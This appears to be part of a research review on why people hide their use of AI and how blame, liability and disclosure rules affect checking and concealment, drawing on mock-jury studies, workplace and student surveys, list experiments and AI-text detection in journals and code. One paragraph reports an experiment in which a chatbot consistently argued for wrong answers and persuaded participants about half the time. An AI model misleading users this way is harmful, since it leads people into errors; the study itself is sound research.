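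The last row of the table shows the behavior closest to hidden AI use in these experiments. Some participants admitted choosing "solve" just to collect the bonus when they already agreed with the AI. The rules allowed this, and giving the same answer as the AI doesn't prove that someone failed to look at the image. But if an employer rewards independent work or punishes reliance on AI, staff could easily start presenting AI answers as their own.

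Greater effort also helps only if people can tell when the AI is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded them 48% of the time, about as often as a chatbot that was always right. When people learned after each conversation whether their answer had been correct, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 21% of the time. Nobody in these experiments faced blame, so they don't show how much harder people would check if they feared it. But they suggest that someone who signs off on AI output will have trouble getting better at checking it without learning which approvals were mistakes, whatever the penalty.

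### What jurors punish

Blame affects signers partly through what they expect others to hold against them. In experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, people held a human more responsible for a team's error when the teammate was an AI. Mock-jury studies get closer to a real penalty because participants decide whether a doctor should be liable.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed a bleed in a stroke patient's brain, and the patient sued. Participants read different accounts of what the AI had found. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a second experiment by the same researchers, with 282 participants, that varied how many times the radiologist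 had looked at the scan.

| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once, afterwards | 75% |
| AI flagged the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan before and after | 53% |

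The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Overruling a correct AI raised the chance of losing the case by nearly 20 percentage points. The radiologist was slightly less likely to lose after missing the bleed along with the AI than after missing it alone, though the difference could be chance. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to agree with the AI, which is the opposite of what a supporter of strict liability would want. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that radiologists risk too much by wrongly disagreeing with AI, and that this leads to unnecessary scans and worry for patients.

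Some evidence suggests that radiologists' judgments depend on whether they expect the AI's results to be kept on file. In the pilot study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, six radiologists judged the same chest X-rays several times, with and without AI results, some of them deliberately wrong. Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of the abnormalities in question. When the AI wrongly reported nothing, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%. They also raised more false alarms when the AI did. Their false-alarm rate in those cases was 86.0% when they believed the AI's results would be kept and 80.5% when they believed the results would be deleted. This fits a fear of contradicting the AI on the record, but the difference is modest and comes from only six people.

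The jury results also give radiologists and hospitals a reason to leave AI out of the record. A radiologist who overruled a correct flag would do better if the jury never heard about it, since only 56% of jurors sided with the patient when no AI was involved. Deleting the flag would destroy the evidence that the AI had been right. A radiologist who expects to disagree with the AI often might prefer not to use it, much as the freelancers in Almog's study used AI less when their reliance on it was visible.

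Reading the scan twice, first without the AI's result, removed almost all of the extra blame. Jurors apparently gave credit for a careful procedure even though it led to the same wrong answer. This is a more useful incentive, because a radiologist who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's result can compare the two. Reading twice takes longer, as the lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, acknowledged to AJMC (2026), and it protects against blame only if the hospital can prove that the first reading took place.

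### Standard and unusual advice

In the radiology cases, the doctor disagreed with a correct AI about a fact. Treatment decisions are less clear-cut, because an AI may recommend a treatment most doctors wouldn't give. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked American adults to judge a doctor whose chemotherapy dose had harmed a cancer patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German participants, including doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

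Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7:

| | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted unusual advice | Rejected unusual advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

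Every group thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting that advice gave the doctor little or no protection, even though it meant giving the standard treatment. So a doctor who worries about liability has a clear reason to follow an AI that recommends the usual care, but no strong reason to follow or overrule one that doesn't.

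The pressure to agree may be weakening. Among American adults, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. It could shrink further as jurors learn by using chatbots that AI makes mistakes. Mock jurors who learned about error rates were more lenient towards the radiologist. But a doctor deciding today has to guess what a jury will think several years from now.

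### How much care blame buys

Accountability probably makes people check more, at least when they wouldn't otherwise expect anyone to look at their work. The effect is clearest among students and people doing unfamiliar tasks, and doubtful among professionals such as pilots, who already answer for their mistakes. When researchers measured accuracy with a recent AI tool, people's behaviour changed a lot but their accuracy improved only slightly overall, and the benefit came from focusing effort on the cases where the AI was weak.

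None of these experiments compared a mild punishment with a harsh one. They tested the prospect of scrutiny, a bonus or a label, so they can't show what effect adding a $5,000 fine would have when a supervisor already reads the work. An employer could also increase scrutiny without waiting for a real mistake. The MIT Industrial Performance Center (2026) suggests inserting random errors into AI-assisted work to see whether staff catch them.

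None of the experiments gave participants a chance to discover an error of their own and hide it, either. The researchers chose the images, planted the mistakes or controlled the aid, so they could count every error whether or not anyone admitted it. Participants could avoid blame only by checking. A lawyer or doctor who finds a mistake after signing can also say nothing, and may well get away with it. The same penalty would then prompt less care than it does in a laboratory.

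## Surveys of workers and students who hide AI use

Survey estimates of how many workers hide their use of AI range from about one in five to three in five. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions. Some pollsters asked whether people had lied, some whether they had kept quiet, and some what they would do in a hypothetical case. Pollsters have rarely asked what people did after finding a mistake, so the answers are much better evidence about hidden use than about hidden errors.

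### From keeping quiet to lying

The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI. It covered about 48,000 people. Its best-known figure is that 57% of employees had used AI in "non-transparent ways". Melbourne Business School says the study included more than 32,000 workers from 47 countries.

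The question began "At your work, how often have you…" and listed several kinds of behaviour. Two of them were about transparency:

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided revealing AI use | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| Presented AI content as their own | 45% | 16% | 39% |

61% had avoided revealing their AI use at least once, and 55% had presented AI content as their own. Startup Daily gives the same two figures. The 57% figure can't be the share who had done at least one of these, because that share must be at least 61%. It looks like an average of the two. All three figures include people who answered "rarely". Without them, the 61% drops to 42% and the 55% to 39%.

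Neither survey item specifies whether anyone was entitled to know about the AI use. An employee who doesn't mention using a chatbot to tidy up an email could truthfully tick "avoided revealing", and so could a doctor who leaves AI use out of a patient's notes against official guidance. Only the doctor's omission counts as hidden use here, because the guidance called for disclosure.

A survey commissioned by WalkMe (2025), an SAP-owned company that sells software for guiding employees through other programs, asked about something closer to lying. Of the 1,000 American workers polled by Propeller Insights, 49% admitted they had "claimed not to use AI to avoid judgment". *'AI shame' is running rampant in the corporate sector* (Lichtenberg, 2025), Fortune's article on the survey, gives the figure as 48.8% and describes it as hiding AI use, which is broader because people can hide something without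 denying it.

The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* reports a survey of 7,200 adults in the United States, Europe and Latin America by Use.AI, a company that gives customers access to several AI models. Forty-six percent said they would not reveal AI's part in work presented under their own name, while 54% said other people should disclose their AI use. The two groups probably overlap, but since the percentages add up to 100%, most of those who want others to disclose could be willing to do so themselves.

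Atlassian's 2026 survey was much more reassuring, with nearly 80% of workers saying they were open about using AI. But people may be more willing to claim openness than to admit hiding something, because openness is a virtue. Based on its experiment on how colleagues judge AI users, Atlassian warns that people who see honesty punished will stop talking about AI.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Share |
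|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees in 47 countries | Had avoided revealing AI use, at least rarely | 61% |
| WalkMe, 2025 | US workers who use AI | Had claimed not to use AI, to avoid judgment | 49% |
| Use.AI, 2026 | Adults in several regions | Would not reveal AI's role in their work | 46% |
| Atlassian, 2026 | Workers | Were open about using AI | Nearly 80% |

These companies all sell AI products or advice about AI, and a finding that workplaces handle AI badly helps their business. That probably affects which numbers reach the headlines, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

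### The fall in WalkMe's figures

WalkMe repeated its survey in June 2026 with 2,037 American workers who use AI. *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026) reports that the share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5% in a year. WalkMe attributes the drop to workers "becoming more comfortable".

With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points, so a fall of 16 points needs another explanation. WalkMe's may be right, since people have less reason to disguise their AI use if it has become normal in their office. Imas, an economist who has studied how students report their AI use, predicted in 2025 that the shame would be fairly short-lived.

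However, the share who said they had pretended to know about AI in a meeting fell by almost the same amount, from 45.2% to 28.3%. Greater comfort with AI could explain both falls. So could a 2026 sample that was less willing to admit to things, or that included many newer users with fewer occasions to do either. Both surveys included only people who use AI at work, and that group changes as more people start using it.

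Respondents may also have changed what they mean by "passing off". Someone who sees AI as an ordinary tool, like a spellchecker, may still not mention using it but no longer consider that passing anything off. Fewer people would then admit to passing off work, even though their employers would know no more about their AI use than before.

It's also unclear which of the 2025 figures come from the same survey question. WalkMe's 2025 release says 62% of Gen Z workers had "hidden their use altogether". Fortune gives 62.6% for the same group, but says they completed work with AI and pretended it was all their own effort. These appear to be two descriptions of one question. The 48.8% who hid their use and the 48.7% who passed off AI work could also be one result or two. The difference matters because denying AI use is not the same as not mentioning it, and the trend could be in either.

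WalkMe did not ask whether employers had become more lenient, so the fall can't show what a change in punishment does.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

People may hide their AI use because they fear discipline, fear looking lazy or incompetent, want to keep an advantage over colleagues, worry about their jobs, or see no reason to mention it. If employers stopped punishing AI errors, only the fear of discipline would clearly shrink, and only among employees who feared punishment for a mistake rather than for using AI at all.

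None of the surveys above gives a clear figure for how many people are in each group. In its 2025 survey, WalkMe asked whether people had hidden AI use "to avoid judgment", so the results don't show how many did so to avoid a reprimand.

In WalkMe's 2025 data, 53.4% of top executives admitted hiding their AI use, slightly more than workers overall. Executives usually have less to fear from company discipline than junior staff do, so their concealment probably has more to do with reputation. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but if fear of discipline were the main cause, one would expect executives to hide their use less often than other workers. In the Melbourne survey, high earners were also the group most likely to report using AI in "complacent or inappropriate" ways, a category that includes hiding it.

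Students give similar reasons. At the University of Chicago, researchers asked 98 undergraduates why students might under-report their AI use. The main themes were shame and worry about seeming incompetent, according to the university's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, quotes some who said that admitting it was like admitting you were "lazy" or unable to do the coursework independently. One thought students feared being caught and possibly expelled. Because these students were explaining other people's behaviour, they could be candid more easily, but they were also partly guessing.

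Du and He (2026), in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention*, surveyed 1,346 Chinese university students to measure how strongly different worries are associated with an intention to hide AI use. The students rated statements from 1 to 5. Those who saw more risk in using AI, thought others disapproved of it, or found the rules unclear were more afraid of being judged badly, and students with that fear were more inclined to hide their AI use.

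| Worry | Link to fear of a bad opinion | Indirect link to intention to conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bad consequences | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Stigma | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Unclear policy | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The figures are standardised, so 0.34 means a student one standard deviation higher on perceived risk was about a third of a standard deviation higher on fear, with the other worries held constant. The indirect link between perceived risk and concealment is 0.34 multiplied by 0.38, the link between fear and concealment.

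Risk has the largest coefficient, but Du and He define it as a combination of academic penalties, loss of credibility and damage to reputation, so it doesn't isolate fear of punishment. They also assume that risk leads to concealment by making students afraid of what others think, so their model doesn't separately account for students who only want to avoid a failing grade. Students who felt safe from embarrassment and damage to their standing were less inclined to conceal AI use, and students tended to feel safer when they thought the rules were fair and had support from teachers and classmates.

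Some people may hide their AI use to protect their jobs. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, told Fortune that feeding your expertise into a company's AI system is "putting a sword on your neck", because a manager may then need three people instead of ten. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives no figure for how many people hide their use for this reason. But someone who can now do a day's work in an hour has an obvious motive to hide it, for fear of redundancy or just a larger workload. In WalkMe's 2026 survey, 51% said AI had led their manager or team to expect more output in the same time.

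Freelancers may have the weakest reason to disclose AI use. Most of those in one interview study did not volunteer it. This is different from denying it to a client who asks, and some clients may not care, but it is concealment if the contract requires disclosure. Interviews are good at bringing out distinctions like this one, but they can't show how common each reason for not disclosing is.

Fear of formal punishment therefore seems to be one reason people hide AI use, but probably not the most common one. To estimate what percentage hide it mainly for this reason, researchers would need to ask people who have hidden their AI use for their main reason, offer discipline and embarrassment as separate answers, and ask about errors separately from use.

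### Threats that workers haven't heard

People can fear a punishment only if they know about it or suspect it. In a 2026 survey, 78% of executives wanted to discipline unapproved AI use, while 21% of workers recalled a warning. The gap may exist because many executives never acted on this preference, or because some workers forgot a warning or never used an unapproved tool.

Most workers, though, don't seem to have been responding to an explicit threat. If four in five recall no warning, and hiding is as common as the Melbourne figures suggest, a large share of hidden use must have started without one. Workers could still have inferred a threat, for example from reading about lawyers sanctioned for invented citations.

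These threats are also for using unapproved tools, not for making mistakes. An employee who reported an error made with such a tool would also have to admit using it, so a promise not to punish errors would offer little reassurance.

### Asking students about other students

People may also hide their AI use from pollsters, even in anonymous surveys. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, would make all the direct figures too low. The University of Melbourne and KPMG acknowledge this possibility for their own figures.

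Indirect questioning is one way to get around underreporting, since people who are embarrassed to admit their own AI use may be willing to report other people's. *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) surveyed 338 students at the University of Chicago about their own AI use and then about their peers'. About 60% of the students reported using AI themselves, compared with 90% for their peers.

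The gap was even wider for frequency of use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Imas said that students most commonly reported using AI zero to one day a week themselves, while their median answer for their peers was four to five days.

Imas thinks the true share is close to 90%. He cites the explanations from the second survey and having seen ChatGPT on students' screens from the back of a lecture room. He concedes that nobody can be sure without access to what students do on their computers.

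Students may overestimate how many of their peers use AI, because a classmate using a chatbot is easier to notice than one who is reading. One student in the second survey suggested that a small group of heavy users had led others to think that most people relied on AI. The Hechinger Report notes that students have long overestimated how much their peers drink, take drugs and have casual sex. If they make the same mistake about AI, the 60% figure could reflect honest answers even though the 90% figure is too high.

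The wording may also explain part of the gap, because a question about a typical person doesn't measure how many people do something. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of the students believed that "the average student" used AI. If 60% of students used it, the average student would be a user, and all respondents could answer yes without lying or misjudging their peers. The wording doesn't account for the gap in days per week, which is harder to explain without embarrassment or exaggeration.

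The second survey asked students to explain a gap that the researchers had shown them. The answers show that students find embarrassment a believable explanation, but not that it caused the gap.

Imas expects the opposite bias in some workplaces where the boss wants everyone to use AI, because employees who avoid it may exaggerate how much they use it. Surveys could then overstate AI use in enthusiastic companies and understate it in suspicious ones, making comparisons between the two unreliable.

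The Chicago survey covered any use of AI, including uses a professor might encourage, so it does not estimate how many students broke a rule or hid a mistake.

### List experiments

A list experiment lets people reveal a behaviour without admitting it. Researchers randomly split people into two groups and show both a list of harmless statements, adding the sensitive statement to one group's list. Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them, not which ones.

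If the group with the short list reports an average of 1.10 true statements and the group whose list adds the sensitive statement reports 1.24, the extra 0.14 must come from that statement. This means about 14% of people have done what it describes, though nobody can tell which people.

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and concluded that students conceal cheating with AI when asked directly. According to the newsletter The Cheat Sheet, the study surveyed nearly 1,400 students in May 2023, and the list produced an estimate almost three times as high as the direct question did. ChatGPT was about six months old at the time and few universities had settled rules for it, so the result is better evidence that students lie about AI cheating in surveys than of how common such cheating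 is now.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, a newer list experiment, found much less concealment. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 paid research participants on the platform Prolific. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. The other 1,996 answered two lists of statements, one of which included a statement about using AI in this way. The harmless statements covered topics such as whether their latest study had involved audio or video.

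| Method | Had used AI on a study | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 11.3% | 8.7% to 14.3% |
| List experiment | 14.2% | 9.7% to 18.7% |

The difference could easily be due to chance. Even the upper end of the list experiment's range is well below three times the direct answer, so the Vietnamese result doesn't seem to carry over to these workers. But the Vietnamese students were asked about cheating, while the Prolific statement covered any help from AI, including help that a study allowed. The workers had less to hide because the wording didn't accuse them of anything.

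List experiments are imprecise. The list estimate has a wider range than the direct one, even though it came from four times as many people. List experiments can also confuse people, so Sehgal and colleagues made respondents pass a practice question first. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that methods designed to get honest answers can backfire by causing confusion or making a topic seem more sensitive. A list also hides answers only from the researcher, so people who don't want to admit the behaviour to themselves will still leave it out of their count.

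### Comparing answers with chat histories

Sehgal and colleagues also had records of what people did, which most surveys lack. A separate group of 408 Prolific workers had donated their ChatGPT histories. The researchers matched the times of the chats to 712,930 study submissions and found that 68.4% of these workers had used ChatGPT for help at least once.

The 68.4% and 14.2% figures are not directly comparable because all the donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, while about 63% of the surveyed workers said in a follow-up that they did. If weekly users in the survey behaved like the donors and nobody else ever used AI on a study, the true figure for the whole survey would be about 43%, roughly three times the list estimate and nearly four times the direct one.

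On this rough calculation, even the list experiment missed most of the people who had used AI. But several things besides concealment could explain that:

- The donors had completed about 1,750 submissions each, on average. AI help appeared in only 1% of submissions, so many workers may have used it once or twice over several years and forgotten.
- The researchers used an AI model to identify which chats had helped with a study. A human coder agreed with it about 88% of the time in a sample of submissions that overlapped with a chat. With so many submissions per person, one mistaken match was enough to count somebody as a user.
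- Donors had more experience on the platform than an average worker might have, which gave them more opportunities.

These workers had little reason to fear punishment from the researchers running the studies, who approved 99.6% of the submissions that involved AI. The researchers also paid in all 60 cases where the instructions visible in the chats explicitly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record. If workers did hide their AI use, they had not learned to do so from actual punishment. They may still have feared losing their accounts, and may not have felt safe answering a survey on Prolific about cheating on Prolific.

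The donated histories also show why the share of people who have ever hidden AI use is a poor measure of how much work it affects. In those histories, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the submissions with AI help. If hidden use in hospitals or law firms is similarly concentrated, it could affect only a few files or most of them, even where a survey finds that half the staff have hidden AI use.

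### Stricter rules and more rule-breaking

The Melbourne survey comes closest to linking strict rules with misuse of AI. It asked employees whether they had broken AI rules or uploaded sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public tools, and compared answers across workplaces with different policies.

| Employer's policy on generative AI | Had done such things |
|---|---|
| Ban | 67% |
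| Policy guiding its use | 56% |
| Employee not sure | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

The University of Melbourne and KPMG take this as a sign that outright bans may not work. The published results don't show whether bans lead people to hide their AI use, because the table covers only rule-breaking and the answers about hiding aren't split by policy.

Even a matching table for hiding AI use would not show that rules cause hiding. Part of the pattern is true by definition, since employees can't easily break a policy that doesn't exist. The same problem would affect data on hiding, because where no rule requires disclosure, staying silent breaks no rule and people may not think of it as concealment.

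Causation could also run the other way. A company may ban chatbots because it has just found that staff put confidential files into one. Some employers also differ in ways that affect both their policies and how often such incidents happen. A bank, for example, has more sensitive data than a garden centre, more staff who use AI, and more lawyers to write policies.

A ban can also raise the share of AI users who hide their use even if few people start hiding it. Suppose 100 employees use AI and 30 of them hide it. After a ban, 60 of the 70 open users stop, and the other ten continue in secret. All 40 remaining users now hide their use, so the share has risen from 30% to 100%, although only ten people started hiding it. A survey of AI users would show a sharp rise in concealment, while the employer might be satisfied that total use had fallen by more than half.

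Du and He found that students who see more risk intend to hide their AI use more, but hiding it may also make students feel at greater risk. Du and He say that a survey taken at one point in time can't establish which came first. Their data are also limited to self-reported intentions from students in one country.

Other research on students suggests that the clarity of a rule may matter as well as its severity. *Everyone's Using It, But No One Is Allowed to Talk About It* (2026) found that students considered university policies generic, inconsistent and confusing, and routinely failed to follow them. Groups of friends worked out their own norms instead, and "AI shame" often led students to hide their use. Imas describes similar inconsistency among professors at his university, where some encourage AI and others threaten harsh consequences if they detect it. A student with both kinds of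 professor could reasonably decide not to tell either about using AI.

Adnin and colleagues (2025) studied how students conceal their use of generative AI and found that teachers' responses included lower grades and clearer rules. Like any penalty for hiding, a lower grade should encourage disclosure only if teachers are more lenient with students who admit using AI.

In a better test, a company with many branches could introduce a penalty for AI errors in a randomly chosen subset of them and run a list experiment in all of them before and after. It would need to measure how many people used AI as well as how many users hid it, and to ask whether employees had made mistakes because of AI and told anyone about them. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of employees said they had made such mistakes in their work.

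## Undeclared AI use found in published text and code

Researchers can measure hidden AI use on a large scale by looking for signs of AI in finished work and checking whether the author declared it, instead of asking people whether they hide it.

### Detected and declared use

The American Association for Cancer Research ran an AI detector on 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 peer reviews submitted to ten of its journals between 2021 and 2024. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, reports that the detector flagged 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviews in 2024. False alarms can explain very little of this, because the detector flagged only 0.22% of the abstracts submitted before ChatGPT came out.

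The AACR required authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than 25% did, according to a Nature report cited in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). If that figure refers to authors who had used AI, and holds for the abstracts flagged for AI text, more than 2,000 of the roughly 12,000 abstracts submitted in 2024 contained undeclared AI text.

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found an even wider gap in published articles. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and only 76, about one in a thousand, disclosed AI help with the writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but their estimate of AI content was then about 40 times as high. This ratio is rough because they looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments. A few journals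 collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form, so some authors who appear not to have disclosed AI use may have told the editor.

Newspapers also rarely disclose AI use. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covers 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025. A detector flagged about 9% of them as at least partly AI-generated. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% of authors had not disclosed any AI use. Flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as the others to contain invented claims. This is rare evidence that undeclared AI use and errors occur together, though small local papers use more AI and may also have fewer people to check facts. It doesn't show that any of the authors knew about the errors.

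### How a detector estimates AI use

One method estimates how much of a collection of papers is AI-written without judging each paper. Suppose a word appears in 1% of abstracts written by people and 21% of those written by AI. If the word appears in 5% of this year's abstracts, about a fifth of all this year's abstracts are probably AI-written, because (5 − 1) / (21 − 1) = 0.2. Real studies combine many words and find the mixture of human and AI text that best fits the whole collection. Liang et al. (2025) used shifts in word frequency to estimate that AI had modified up to 22% of computer science papers, in data that ended in 2024.

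Other detectors score each document. One, made by the company Pangram, splits a text into passages of about 300 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI writing, and reports the share of passages above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the detector flags less human writing by mistake but misses more AI text.

unslop (2026), which also makes a detector, set its threshold so that it flagged 0.4% of papers written before ChatGPT. At that setting, the detector catches 85% of AI-written academic text. About a third of new papers on the preprint site arXiv exceeded the threshold.

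The same detector can be reliable in one collection and unreliable in another. The following table applies unslop's two rates to 10,000 imaginary papers:

| Papers that used AI | AI papers flagged | Human papers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,700 | 32 | 2% |
| 100 (1%) | 85 | 40 | 32% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 or 9 | 40 | 82% |

When AI use is rare, most papers are human-written, so even a tiny false positive rate makes a large share of the flags wrong. An editor who accused all 125 flagged authors in the middle row would be wrong about 40 of them.

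The overall estimate is still good, because the editor can correct for both kinds of mistake:

AI share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

In the middle row, this is (1.25 − 0.4) / (85 − 0.4), which gives the right answer, 1%. The correction doesn't require knowing which 40 authors are innocent.

The estimates depend on accurate error rates, which may change if people start to write more like chatbots. If the false-positive rate rose to 2% and nobody noticed, the estimate in the middle row would almost triple, to 2.9%, while the one in the top row would rise only from 20% to 21.5%. Detector errors are therefore a serious problem for any claim about rare use, but a minor one for the AACR's 23%.

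He and Bu warn that detectors may mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI text. The risk varies by detector. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes a test on more than 10,000 peer reviews from 2022, in which Pangram's detector marked none as fully AI-generated and 12 as AI-edited. Pangram (2025) reported that 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, were AI-generated.

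### Why authors leave out a declaration

An author may not know that a declaration is necessary. Policies often ask for disclosure of "substantial" help, but Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, points out that the term has no clear boundary. A scholar may develop an argument in conversation with a chatbot, rewrite every sentence, and sincerely consider the AI's part minor. Loi argues that authors resolve such doubts in their own favour, especially for the work that matters most to their careers. This argument about incentives is plausible, but Loi offers no data on whether important papers have larger disclosure gaps.

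Authors also forget how they used AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites an experiment in which people often misremembered, a week later, whether an idea or sentence had come from them or from the AI. They made the most mistakes when they had worked on it with the AI. A researcher who writes a disclosure months after the first draft could easily leave out some of the AI use.

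Others don't disclose AI use because they expect to be penalized for it. Research that Ahmetoglu and colleagues review describes authors who disclosed AI use and felt that honesty might be punished. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* (2026) describes mathematicians who use AI every day and recommend it to colleagues but hesitate to mention it in a paper because "it might get us judged". In the AACR's data, manuscripts containing AI text had a substantially higher rejection rate before peer review. Editors may have been reacting to poor papers rather than to AI, but either way, authors who hear about the pattern have a reason not to disclose.

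Of the AACR abstracts the detector flagged, at most the 2,000 or so undeclared ones involved deliberate hiding. Some authors forgot to declare AI use, some thought the rule didn't cover translation or editing, and a few didn't use AI at all. The total number who hid AI use could still be higher, because the detector misses authors who disguised the text well or used AI only for ideas.

### Journals and conferences with different rules

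Requiring disclosure of AI use may not increase it. About 70% of the 5,114 journals He and Bu studied had an AI policy, nearly always one that required disclosure. Journals with policies published two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use, roughly the share expected if the policies had made no difference. AI text also increased at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. But He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some rules may have been too recent to affect the papers.

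Some computer science conferences get far more declarations. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found declarations in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026 and 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Both conferences had disclosure policies. The papers are also newer than most of those He and Bu searched, and computer scientists may be less embarrassed about using AI.

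AI disclosure statements often leave out what readers want to know. The 109 researchers whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed thought disclosure was most necessary for tasks such as generating synthetic data or proposing hypotheses, but authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code. Only 35 of 65 leading conferences had a disclosure policy, and none of the four major computing societies specified what details to include.

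The AACR banned its peer reviewers from using AI in late 2023, but the ban had at most a brief effect. The number of flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter and then started rising again. Evanko and Di Natale call this a drop of more than 50%, but their counts show a drop of 26%, which could be due to chance with numbers this small.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS went further and punished authors. In 2026 its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes and required authors to state how they had used it. NeurIPS (2026) checked 969 submissions with Pangram's detector, rejected 178 and asked for proof of compliance for another 123.

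The organisers rejected any paper with an AI score of at least 90%, but the threshold fell to 50% for authors who had denied using AI or declared nothing. An author whose paper scored 60% could therefore avoid rejection by declaring some AI use. In the terms of the economic models, this is a self-report discount, but it applied only to papers scoring between 50% and 90%.

The ban did not stop authors from submitting AI-written papers. The share of papers with the maximum score rose from 8.2% in 2025, before the new rule, to 28.2%. These authors had read that rejection was possible but hadn't yet seen the conference reject anyone for it. Submissions in 2027 will be a better test of whether enforcement leads to less AI use, more declarations or better concealment.

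### Disclosure in mathematics

Mathematicians began declaring AI use in large numbers before most of them had to. In April 2026, 4% of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged it, and by August 25% did, according to Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, as Quanta Magazine (November 2026) reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

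For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026), a mathematician at Ghent University, read all 152 new preprints in two fields from one week in September. 35% had a statement that AI had helped with the mathematics itself, and another 5% had a statement that it had helped only with things like language or figures. 4% had a statement that no AI was used, and 56% had no statement.

De Bie then emailed every paper's authors and asked those without a statement to add one. He had received 33 replies when he wrote up the results, and several authors promised to add one in their next revision. He had no power to punish them. Their response suggests that some had left the statement out because nobody had asked for it, though people who reply to such an email are probably more willing to disclose than those who ignore it.

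The rise in disclosure doesn't necessarily mean that mathematicians have become more honest. AI became much more useful for research mathematics during 2026, so the number of users must have grown too. If use and disclosure both rose sixfold between April and August, the share of users who disclosed would have stayed the same. Nobody has a good count of users, because detectors find AI prose but miss a proof that a mathematician took from a chatbot and wrote up by hand.

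The figures do show that fear of being judged doesn't always keep disclosure near zero. Crediting AI with part of a proof may be easier once respected colleagues do it. Mandatory rules may soon increase disclosure further. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements, and De Bie reports that Springer plans to require them for new submissions by the end of the year. Comparing Springer's journals before and after the change, with other publishers' journals as a control, would help separate the effect of a rule from the general trend.

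### Undeclared AI in software

Programmers can disclose AI help in a commit (a saved change to the code) or a pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project). In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) compared such records with programmers' survey answers. Of 917 respondents, 715 said they used AI for quantum computing tasks. In the median quantum project, only 0.43% of pull requests disclosed AI use.

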